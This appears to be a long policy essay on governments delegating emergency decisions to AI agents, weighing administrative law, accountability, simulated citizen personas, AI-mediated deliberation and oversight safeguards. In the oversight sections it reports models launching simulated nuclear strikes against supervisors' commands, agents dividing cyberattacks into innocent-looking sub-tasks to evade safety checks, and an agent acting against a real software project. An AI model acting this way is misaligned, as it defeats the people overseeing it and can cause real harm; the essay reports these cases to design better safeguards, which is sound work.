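An automatic system's instruction is sometimes better than a person's judgment, and sometimes there is no time to consult a person. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the air traffic controller and the other followed its automatic collision-avoidance system. International rules now give the system's instruction priority over a controller's, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*, an Australian study of the law on AI agents. Similarly, when a power grid's frequency falls too far, relays disconnect whole districts within seconds, in an order that people set in advance.

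These two systems are good precedents for a narrow kind of delegation, because engineers can test them against physical measurements and the people responsible chose the rule in advance. Deciding which district should go without heating on the third day of a blackout is different. The answer depends on what people owe each other, and officials have time to consult those affected, such as the hospital.

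Speed also reduces the number of staff needed. With the Maven Smart System, a US military targeting tool, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand, according to Kahn and colleagues. But twenty people cannot examine each target as closely as two thousand could. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standing procedures might require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would produce bad decisions even if no individual soldier was biased.

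Human decisions have faults too. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. Caputo adds that people can often correct an algorithm once they find the problem, which may be impossible with a judge. Until they correct it, however, the fault affects every case.

Consistency is a weaker argument for using language models than for using ordinary software. Fixed rules give two identical applicants the same answer, but a language model may not, because rewording the question can change its advice, as Shrivastava and colleagues found. A ministry that wants equal treatment may do better to have a language model help write the rules and a simpler program apply them.

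### What administrative law requires

Governments already give power to bodies that know more than their supervisors. A legislature cannot set every technical limit, so it creates an expert agency, and courts check the agency's work even though judges know less about the subject. Caputo uses American administrative law to work out the conditions under which AI systems might take over parts of AI regulation. Most of these conditions would make sense for the ministry's agents too.

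Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. For the grid agents, "Keep demand below supply at the lowest cost and never disconnect a hospital" would be a better mandate than "Manage the emergency", because it at least gives a court or a minister a standard to judge them by. Some decisions should stay with people or be made under close human direction. Caputo's examples are setting thresholds for critical risks and using autonomous AI in the military.

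An agency also has to consider the evidence before it and give its true reasons, not ones it thought of later. This lets a judge who knows nothing about power grids check whether the agency ignored the hospitals' report. People affected by a new rule receive notice and can comment before it takes effect, partly because they often know things the agency does not.

Caputo admits that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI. The comparison with a government agency is weakest on the duty to give reasons. A court that doubts an agency's reasons can demand its internal documents and question its staff. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any decision, and those reasons may not describe what produced it. In Wolfe's Arctic game, it was unclear from the AI's stated rationale whether its invented safety zone was a bluff or a mistake. Caputo hopes that methods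 for inspecting a model's reasoning and internal workings could one day give people more assurance about AI than they have about human agencies. Without reliable methods, agents could meet a duty to give reasons with the after-the-fact justification that the law is supposed to rule out.

Agencies are also made up of people, who can refuse an unlawful instruction, lose their jobs or go to prison, whereas an agent has no career to protect. Replacing an agency's staff takes years, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, leaving the ministry with a different model from the one it approved. The Australian state of New South Wales partly addresses this by requiring its agencies to reassess an AI system whenever its risk, context or functionality changes.

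The usual reason for deferring to an agency is its expertise. That reason does not justify deferring to the ministry's agents, because the tests of simulations against human players and real outcomes do not establish that agents are better than experienced officials at predicting what a neighbouring government or a hospital will do.

Another difficulty is that agents can themselves delegate. At common law, someone who acts for another person generally may not pass on that authority without permission, because the other person chose whose judgement to rely on. AI agents can create further agents faster than anyone could approve them. Blycha and colleagues think the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to AI agents, so the ministry's mandate should state whether its agents may recruit others and for what purposes.

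### Thousands of decisions and one official

Australian federal agencies must name an official who is accountable for their use of AI. Blycha and colleagues argue that when an agency uses agents at scale, such officials "cannot attend to each act". Suppose, for example, that the ministry's agents make 5,000 decisions a day about disconnections, exemptions and fuel deliveries. An official who worked for eight hours without a break would have less than six seconds for each. If each review took two minutes, the official could review 240 decisions a day, or just under 5%.

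Asking the official to approve all 5,000 would be worse than useless, because fatigue would make approval a reflex and the log would show the official's name beside decisions they had barely considered. It would be better for the official to write the rules beforehand and review only the cases the rules don't settle. If those were 2% of the total, the official would have 100 a day to review, with almost five minutes for each.

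Blycha and colleagues propose roughly this, as part of an agent registration system that they are promoting. They concede that rules written in advance can leave out something important, and that their system cannot control how carefully a person considers a case. Bad rules can also do harm on a large scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated income-averaging method to claim debts from welfare recipients, and a royal commission found the method unlawful. Checking the calculation of each debt would not have helped, because the fault was in the method.

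Courts are unlikely to let an institution blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Under Australian law, a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the individual steps. Liability is harder to assign when agents from a ministry, a grid company and a contractor have all contributed to one mistake. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that liability may depend on how much control an operator has over its agent, which would give operators a reason to exercise less control.

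The individual official may be in the most awkward position. Once a tool outperforms people at a reasonable cost, the legal duty to take care can become a duty to use it, while the official remains responsible for the result. An official who wrongly overrides the agents will have to explain that decision, while one who wrongly follows them can point to the recommendation. Even officials with no automation bias might therefore follow advice they doubt.

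### Governments that have given agents a role

No other country has given an AI system as high a formal rank as Albania, which in September 2025 made the chatbot Diella a minister to fight corruption in public procurement. The country's information-society agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Despite the title, it remains unclear whether Diella may award a contract or only assess the bids, and whose signature makes an award binding.

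A year later, the agency that built Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called the chatbot a smokescreen for misuse of funds. Prime Minister Edi Rama defended Diella at the United Nations in September 2026 as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The allegations concern the agency and do not show that Diella rigged anything. But they do expose a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister, because the people who write a chatbot's instructions and select its data can still take bribes, and they may be able to favour a bidder before the chatbot reads any offers.

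The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of government to agentic AI, but this target doesn't specify how much the agents may decide. A licensing office could count towards it whether an agent fills in the form for an official to approve or grants the licence itself. The limits that participants favoured at ORF Middle East's roundtable were only recommendations, and it is not clear which officials will sign for the agents' decisions in the services that move.

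Canada has a more precise rule. Its directive on automated decision-making is mandatory for federal institutions and sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The minister who cut off the eastern district would have met that requirement. The directive also requires specific points of human involvement earlier in the process, which may be the more important safeguard. If one of those points had come when the agents reduced twelve options to three, an official would have seen the smelter on the list.

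## Whom the agents speak for and whether the result is legitimate

Even with the smelter on the list, the minister would not have known what people in the eastern district thought, because nobody in the blackout game played them. Adding an agent for them is easy, but the ministry has to decide what to build it from and work out whether anyone in the district would recognise it as representing them.

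### How a stand-in is made, and who gets one

The obvious source for an agent that represents a political party is the party's manifesto. The party chose the words itself, but they don't cover events after the election. Voting records show what legislators did. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) cites a system that predicted individual legislators' votes with 91.8% accuracy, though a vote doesn't show what a legislator would have traded for it. Surveys and interviews can cover people who hold no office. The cheapest method is to invent people. For some of their experiments on agents that deliberate for individuals, Anthis, Prabhu and colleagues had a language model write life stories for imaginary people whose ages, genders and occupations matched the US population. More detailed profiles don't always help, and in Le and colleagues' tests they made one model's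 predictions worse.

Somebody also has to choose who gets an agent. According to *KITA AI*, later stages cannot restore a voice left out at this step. In the current version, a language model proposes the relevant demographic groups and each persona's values, unless the user supplies them. The aim is to include at least the prominent conflicting voices. In a blackout, those would probably be industry, the unions and the hospitals. People who depend on ventilators at home are few and unorganised, so a model that picks groups based on its training data could easily leave them out.

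An accurate agent can also be used against the people it represents. If the ministry can predict how each district would react to losing power, it can send help to the people who would suffer most or cut off the district least likely to protest. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) make the same point about immigrants in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. A government could use the same simulation to design better services for immigrants or to deport them more effectively. Luo and colleagues want affected people to help choose the scenarios and decide which outcomes count before anyone builds the model, because people asked only to comment on finished results have little influence.

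### When the persona outweighs the incentives

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, January 2026) shows how much can depend on the persona. In the experiment, four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, the government could regulate or not, the activist could campaign or not, and the citizen could buy cheap or green products. A table gave every agent's payoff in each of the 16 possible outcomes.

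The measure of success was the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The four green choices together were an equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, including one with a global carbon tax of $200 a ton. In the other 12, the four opposite choices were an equilibrium, which the researchers call the tragedy of the commons. One of these 12 had a trade embargo that made clean production impossible.

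Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether agents received a persona describing their identity and motives or were told only to act strategically, and whether they saw the payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. Every model played each scenario five times per condition. Agents with personas almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when the payoff table showed that it was advantageous. The next table shows how often agents without personas reached an equilibrium.

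| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Tragedy scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | 90% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Llama-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% |

For the larger Qwen model, removing the persona raised the rate in tragedy scenarios from about zero to 90%. The study's title claims more than this result supports. Mistral and Llama never reached the tragedy equilibrium under any condition, so personas can't be what prevented it. The outcome also counts only if all four agents make the tragic choice. Even if the industrialist pollutes every time, one activist can prevent it by campaigning out of conviction, as real activists do when it is against their own interests.

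Qwen-32B's result in the middle column is also hard to explain. If removing personas simply made agents follow the payoffs, it should have done well in the green scenarios, but it fell to 16.6%. Perhaps its agents did not trust the other three to choose green, or the instruction to act strategically made them play selfishly regardless of the payoffs. Testing agents with personas and the same instruction would help to separate these explanations.

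Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached by agents with personas were green. That figure is weak evidence, because green was not an equilibrium in the 12 tragedy scenarios, and the agents hardly ever reached the outcome that was. The models were small and already old, and no real industrialist or activist played the game for comparison.

The paper's broader conclusion, that choosing a persona is a governance decision, is better supported. Across seven wordings of the personas with the same payoffs, the average scenario produced more than two different outcomes. Suppose one official describes the factories as responsible employers who care about their reputation, and the agents representing them agree to ration power. Another official describes the factories as answerable to shareholders, and the agents refuse. If the minister then tells parliament that industry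 would accept rationing, the official who wrote the persona has settled a political question without anyone noticing. The ministry could publish its personas, run several versions, and let the factories write their own.

### Tracing a coalition agreement back to the parties

Van Mulders and colleagues used real manifestos and a real outcome. Their system re-enacts the talks that led the nationalist N-VA, the Christian Democrats of CD&V and the liberals of Open Vld to form a government after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

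Ordinary chatbots represent a party poorly because their training makes them neutral and agreeable, so the researchers retrained the model Gemma 3 separately for each party. They divided each party's manifesto into passages and had a model write questions a citizen might ask, an answer in the party's voice, and a second answer that was noncommittal or came from an opposing ideology. Training first taught the model to imitate the party's answers, then to prefer them to the alternatives. During the talks, each agent could also retrieve up to five manifesto passages per turn. N-VA's model, instructed to act as a neutral broker, drafted the agreement over four rounds on each of 22 policy topics.

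Another model then traced each clause of the simulated agreement to a manifesto, where it could, and compared the clause with the agreement the real parties signed. The table combines results from three simulations.

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | In the real agreement | Partly | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manifesto, intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| A manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
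| Several manifesto passages, combined | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Only an agent's opening statement | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| No source | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |

This kind of tracing would be useful to a citizen. It showed that a guarantee against forced school mergers came from a passage in N-VA's manifesto, and that the agents had made up a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. More than a quarter of the clauses had no basis in any manifesto. These clauses were also the least likely to appear in the real agreement, so an official could use the tracing to decide which parts of a simulated text to distrust.

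To measure influence, the researchers gave a party three points for a clause that survived intact, two for a weakened one and one for contributing to a combined clause. N-VA earned 40.0% of the points, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%. N-VA came first in all three simulations, but the design favoured it because its model wrote every draft and received a measure of each party's voting power. In early trials with an untrained broker, moderate parties did better, so the choice of drafter affects how much influence each party has. Running the talks again with CD&V's model as broker would show how large that effect is. The score also gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on schools.

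No politician or negotiator from the three parties confirmed any of this. A model assigned both sets of labels, and Van Mulders and colleagues leave checking them against human experts to future work. Gemma 3 was also released years after the real agreement, so its training data may have included the agreement. The study also has no baseline to show whether the negotiation improved the prediction. Parties that govern together carry out some of their manifestos anyway, so promises drawn at random from the three manifestos might match the real agreement about as often as the negotiated clauses did.

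### A council that may disagree

*KITA AI* describes a system for cases with no manifesto to consult. The system chooses its personas, and each agent then makes a proposal and gives reasons for it. An agent that objects must quote the argument it is attacking, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes it. The software determines which proposals survive and reports how each would look under several value systems, including one based on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the agents fail to agree, the system shows the policymaker where they disagree and why.

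The rule about unanswered objections makes the debate easy to follow, but it counts an agent's silence as consent. If the agent for the eastern district overlooks one objection in a long exchange, the residents lose a point they had no chance to defend.

The developers built KITA AI around needs that UN officials described to them. They have tested it on past policy debates, limiting its web searches to pages from before the decision, and have altered details of those debates to see whether the proposals change. They give no results from these tests and no evidence that any group recognised itself in the persona meant to represent it. They warn that nobody should regard the output as a consultation with the population.

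### Mediating between real people

The best-known alternative keeps the human participants and uses AI as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. The researchers tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

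In a typical session, about five people each write a short private opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each participant would rank them, and the software uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for another vote. The mediator's predicted rankings are therefore a kind of stand-in for the participants, but the real people read the result a few minutes later and can reject it.

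Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The comparison used 75 groups, each with one randomly chosen member acting as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, though they received some training and a cash bonus for winning statements, and they had no chance to revise after criticism. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. In separate trials, participants preferred the statements revised after criticism to the first versions 64% to 68% of the time. Groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

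Tessler and colleagues repeated the main results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. Much of the later criticism concerns the system's goal rather than the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of debate, so a machine named after him and built to maximise agreement may work against his ideas. Participants in the Tessler experiments never spoke to each other, whereas *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate.

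Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede part of this in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), where they say that people who have never met may not build the trust a compromise needs to last. They also say that the ranking model may interpret non-standard English less accurately, and that with 1,000 opinions it is already hard to check whether a summary contains invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then merging the tables' statements in stages, so people can inspect each one. They have not yet shown that this works.

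### Whether the residents have reason to accept the order

Suppose the ministry adopts all these ideas. It adds an agent for the eastern district, traces every clause of its rationing plan and publishes the debate, then calls the plan legitimate. A decision is **legitimate** if the people bound by it have good reason to accept it even when they disagree. The ministry's claim has five premises: the people affected authorised the process, were represented in it, received reasons they can contest, can hold someone to account, and got a good result.

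A simulation cannot supply the first. If the district's agent votes for the plan, the ministry has obtained consent from a text generator that it configured itself. Voters can authorise the process indirectly, through a parliament that permits the use of agents within the legal limits on delegation. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose something more direct. Verified residents would hold a special currency and spend it for or against letting an agent continue to run. If the people on one side spend amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

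S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five supporters who spend 4 each have a combined support of (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector who spends 36 has a support of 36 and loses, despite spending more than the five supporters combined. The agent receives computing time only if its supporters lead by a set margin and a separate safety certificate is in force.

The formula protects the many from a wealthy few, but it puts minorities at a disadvantage. When n people each spend c, their support is n²c. If the eastern district has a tenth of the country's population and everyone spends one unit, the rest of the country outweighs it by 81 to 1. The district's residents would have to spend 81 units each to match it. Chandra and colleagues exclude irreversible harm from their scheme, which would rule out many decisions in a winter blackout. They also acknowledge that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it,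 a problem they have not solved.

A simulation can do part of what a representative does. For example, a simulated resident may remind officials that the lifts in a tower block stop working when the power fails, and that someone on the ninth floor uses a wheelchair. But people can normally correct or replace their representatives, and residents cannot do either with a persona they have never heard of.

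These tools help most with giving reasons, since a log of objections or a traced clause gives residents something specific to dispute. The dispute must then be able to change the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how this fails in American courts that use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult it, with written warnings and a ban on letting it determine the sentence, but the method is a trade secret, so the court could not verify it and defendants cannot inspect it. A ministry that buys its agents from a supplier could likewise be unable to verify how they work.

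Rost uses three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone independent must be able to see what happened, demand a justification and impose consequences. Logs help show what happened and may help with justification, but consequences require a person who has something to lose. Luo and colleagues warn that the developer, the office that ordered a simulation and the policymaker who used it can each blame the others. The researchers want an official record of who made each choice, and they want someone other than the office that ordered the simulation to validate it.

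Simulations could improve decisions if they predicted well, but the tests so far give little reason to rely on them. Even with a perfect forecast, the minister would learn only that sparing the smelter saves 400 jobs and leaves the district without heating for three nights. Which matters more is a political question. Luo and colleagues fear that a simulation makes such questions look technical, which moves power from elected officials to the people who build the model.

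No government can meet these demands by convening an assembly at ten to six on a freezing evening, and people do accept emergency orders that nobody consulted them about. But they have better reason to accept an order if it follows rules that the public helped to make and an inquiry can examine it afterwards. In the summer, the ministry could debate with real residents which districts go first, and use the agents to find cases that the draft rules do not cover.

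### Agents for people who are now absent

The best defence of using agents as stand-ins for citizens is that ordinary lawmaking also leaves most people out, so an imperfect agent that has at least interviewed a person might be better than no representation at all. Someone who works nights or cares for a parent seldom attends a hearing. Citizens' assemblies are expensive and hear from only a few dozen or a few hundred people. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, where public consultation produced a widely praised system but took 20 years. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores "digital twins", personal agents that would let citizens express a view on individual policies instead of choosing between candidates every few years.

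*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website. Each user's agent interviews the user, keeps a written memory and periodically joins discussions on its own. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank them. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

The agents tended to sound alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745 within a discussion, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Agents with longer notes on their users were no more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents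 express the model's opinion instead of the user's.

Even a small tilt of that kind could decide a vote. Among 10,000 residents, 5,200 might oppose a plan and 4,800 support it, with 1,000 voting in person and agents voting for the other 9,000. If the agents wrongly cast 450 opponents' votes (5% of the 9,000) in favor, the plan would pass by 5,250 to 4,750. Independent errors in both directions would largely cancel out, but agents that share a model tend to err in the same direction.

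Users could correct their agents, and the site emailed them each week about an action that might have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but people who need an agent because they have no time are also the least likely to have time to check it. Correcting an agent's memory also did not change the opinions it had already submitted elsewhere.

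The experiments by Anthis and colleagues point to another inequality. In 5,947 simulated discussions about how to divide a budget, an agent moved the result closer to its user's preference if the user had told it to write more, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later and running on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four rival models also helped. Citizens who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, would therefore have more influence. Organisers could reduce these advantages by giving everyone the same model, instructions and length limit.

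The evidence from people is more favorable to the idea. Participants in the main study by Anthis and colleagues rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent did so for them and 6.1 when a single AI decided after an interview. On fairness, the difference between taking part and sending an agent was not statistically significant. Participants also changed their own budgets almost as much after using an agent (13.9 percentage points) as after taking part themselves (15.4). People may learn something even when they are absent, or they may simply answer differently the second time. However, taking part in this study meant joining a discussion with four AI agents. When asked to compare sending an agent with a discussion among people, participants split evenly.

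Personal agents seem promising for submitting evidence. The night worker could give an interview about this plan and approve a summary, which officials would read alongside everyone else's. Personal agents are much less suitable for casting votes unattended, because the person may never discover how the agent voted. To test whether they improve on invented personas, the ministry could recruit residents of the eastern district, have a personal agent and a ministry-written persona argue for each resident, and ask the residents which came closer to what they would have said.

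### What the public accepts

The available evidence suggests that people accept AI in government more readily as an assistant than as a decision-maker. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which participants considered decisions more legitimate when AI supported officials than when it replaced them, and consistently judged fully automated decisions illegitimate. Most people had not yet used a chatbot in 2020, but familiarity may not have made them more accepting. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance fell between two waves of a survey, although the survey covered matters such as loans, hiring and the release of prisoners rather than political decisions. In a 2026 poll cited by Luo and colleagues, only 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI.

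Most such surveys ask about AI in general, but legitimacy depends on how people respond to a decision that went against them. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this with 181 people. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. Every participant saw decisions that contradicted their preferences, yet those who used the display rated the process as more legitimate and trusted it more.

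This result is encouraging for anyone who has to explain a power cut, but also slightly worrying, because the display changed how people felt about a decision without giving them more control over it. A ministry could use the same method to win acceptance for a bad plan. A stricter experiment would include some decisions that ignored the evidence, to test whether participants noticed.

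## What oversight is proposed and what it can catch

Residents who accept a power cut still depend on someone noticing when the order behind it is wrong. Most proposals for catching such mistakes combine some of these five safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it inspects | When | Who can stop the process | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The proposed act and the brief that comes with it | Before the act | The official who approves | Options that the agents dropped earlier |
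| Source log | Where each claim came from | Usually afterwards | Nobody, unless software blocks claims without a source | False claims with a respectable-looking source |
| Second opinion | The same question, answered separately | Before the decision | Whoever has to settle a disagreement | Errors that both answers share |
| Split work | Each part, against its own test | Before use and at each handover | The tester or the software | Failures that appear only when the parts combine |
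| Separation | Nothing, since it only blocks access to live systems | Throughout an exercise | Nobody has to | Results that people carry out of the exercise |

### Approval before an agent commits

An approval step belongs in the software that turns the model's output into actions, where it applies to every action. When the agents propose to disconnect the eastern district, this software holds the command until an official releases it. Writing "ask the minister first" in the agents' prompt is much weaker. As *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) explains, a rule written as text takes effect once, when the model reads its instructions, and a persuasive player can talk the model out of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands;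 an approval step in the software would have blocked those strikes.

Even a perfect lock only gives an official the chance to refuse. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles false and did not pass it on. Keating's counterexample is an incident from the war with Iran involving false AI intelligence about a Chinese ship, which CNN reported in September 2026. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer, since a real first strike would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. The minister at ten to six has only the brief, so a direct line to the hospitals' duty manager would help more than another confirmation screen.

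Officials may also become worse at checking the agents' orders after several winters of approving them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and keep it through experience, and that deferring to a machine erodes it. To keep officials in practice, the ministry could have them decide a share of cases before they see the agents' recommendations. This would also measure how often they disagree with the agents.

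### Logs that lead back to a source

A good log would let an official trace the "240 beds available" back to the hospitals' report and see that only 40 were free. This works only if the log leads back to a source outside the model. If the planner gets its figure from a "hospital capacity tool" that is really another language model making a guess, the log will list the guess as tool output, just as it would list a meter reading. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) compares such systems with medical software, for which American regulators expect makers to trace decisions to identifiable data. It concludes that a system in which generated text can pass for observation cannot meet that requirement, because nobody can reconstruct what a decision was based on.

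Agents can also rely too heavily on their own records. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone. At each step, the model receives the goal, summaries of earlier steps and the current screen. If a summary implies that an action succeeded but the screen shows that it failed, the model may rely on the summary. In a real blackout, an agent might record that the eastern district got its power back at 20:00 because it had sent the command, even though a jammed breaker had kept the district dark. A person reading the log would not see the error. The ministry would need a rule that meter readings overwrite the agents' records. *Claim Laundering* proposes a gate on the agent's decisions, but for one test it fitted the gate on only 148 decisions from 100 text-based games, a small sample to rely on in an emergency.

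Most people read logs after harm has occurred. A log can prevent harm only if software blocks claims that have no source. Xie and colleagues' claim checker lost almost all its benefit when it could flag false claims but not block them.

### A second opinion

A second model is a poor check on the first if both tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat see the same danger in armed forces, where commanders who share a model lose the differences in thinking that let one of them notice what the model cannot detect. Human teams help, but not if they start from the same faulty summary. The ministry should give its second team the hospitals' original reports and withhold the agents' answer until the team has written its own.

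It also has to decide in advance what happens when the two answers differ. If the process must pause until a named official settles the matter, the second team has real power. Otherwise its objection will probably just be recorded in an annex. This process takes hours, so it suits a decision like buying diesel in October but is too slow for a relay that has to act within seconds.

### Splitting the work into testable parts

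The text-adventure game in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* offers a remedy for adjudicators that make things up. It divides the adjudicator's job into three parts. A language model translates the player's free text into one of a fixed set of operations. Ordinary code then checks the operation and calculates what changes in the game world. A second language model narrates the change. It may add descriptive detail but no new facts that a player could act on, and a scanner flags any such facts it does add. For every move, the software logs the player's words, the operation the first model proposed and the operation the code accepted.

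In the blackout game, the interpreter might translate "we ask heavy industry to reduce demand" as a voluntary request to the factories. The code would look up how much factories have cut their power use after such requests. The narrator could still describe an angry smelter owner, but it could not decide that the request freed 400 megawatts.

Officials could also use the log to test the interpreter by reading 200 of its translations and counting the mistakes. If they found none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and at that rate a game with 40 moves would have a 45% chance of containing at least one misreading. The drawback of the design is that it allows only a fixed list of operations, so the smelter's owner can't telephone the prime minister if no one thought to include that operation.

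Some designers limit the language model's role further. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes a deployed system that works from authentication records, such as logins. A separate model of the network's structure makes the decision in under a tenth of a second. A language model then writes the explanation, which takes up 60% of the median total time of 6.3 seconds. A critic checks the evidence that the explanation cites, and a person approves anything irreversible. However, the system does a single task with clearly structured data. A model of power flows could similarly choose which lines to switch off, but there is no comparable model of what a neighbouring government will do.

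Parts of a system that pass their tests separately can still fail together. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) mentions agents that had passed as safe but carried out cyberattacks by dividing the work among themselves into sub-tasks that each looked innocent. The ministry therefore has to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

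### Keeping exercises apart from live systems

An agent in an exercise should have no working passwords, no internet access and no way to message anyone outside the game. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, an agent acted against a real software project.

Data from an exercise can enter live systems even without an AI agent. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the screens of the North American air defence command as a real Soviet missile attack. A firewall also can't stop an official from copying a figure from a simulation into a purchase order.

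### The demand for a safety case

The ministry could have all five safeguards and still not know whether its system is good enough to use. Matlin would make it prove that first with a **safety case**, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators. Matlin would bar wargames that use language models from informing planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The proposal follows an earlier survey, *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 100 studies.

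Matlin names five ways such a wargame can fail, and the blackout game could suffer from all of them.

**Decision laundering** would occur if the ministry had already decided to spare the smelter and then presented that choice as the finding of a hundred runs. Human approval can't catch this, because the official who approves may be the one doing it. An auditor could catch it by checking whether the ministry wrote down its question and its standard before the runs began.

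**Adjudication opacity** means nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did. For example, the 400 megawatts appeared without a source.

**Role collapse** occurs when an agent stops behaving like the party it plays. The agent playing the neighbouring state might become as accommodating as a customer-service chatbot, or all the players might become harmonious, as Lamparth and colleagues found in their simulated discussions.

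**Escalation through adjudication** can happen without any player choosing to escalate. If the neighbouring state announces a review of its exports and the adjudicator writes that the capital has lost power, the other agents will retaliate for something the neighbour never did. Readers of Payne's study can allow for its accident rule because Payne published the odds. A language model that adjudicates may have a similar tendency to escalate, but with unknown probability.

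A **failure of strategic imagination** would occur if, in a hundred runs about which district to disconnect, no agent suggested opening heated schools. It is the hardest of the five failures to detect because a log doesn't show which ideas are missing.

For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test the AI agents that influence decisions. League and Dawson also want to test such AI with wargames. A wargame can expose a failure, but a game that goes well does not show that an agent is safe, because it covers only the situations the game's designers thought of.

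### A safety case for buying diesel

Suppose the ministry wants to use its simulation for one purpose, which is to help decide how much diesel to store for 20 hospitals. If each generator burns 200 litres an hour and the ministry plans for a 72-hour blackout, it needs

20 × 200 × 72 = 288,000 litres

The number of hospitals and their fuel consumption come from records and engineers, so only the 72-hour length of the blackout is open to question. In some runs the neighbouring state cuts its exports and the blackout lasts 96 hours, which would raise the total to 384,000 litres. The safety case therefore has to show that the longer blackout is credible.

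| Claim | Evidence | What would withdraw the case |
|---|---|---|
| A grid model calculates the length of the blackout, not a language model | The code, the logs and a check of 200 rulings | A ruling that changed the length without a calculation |
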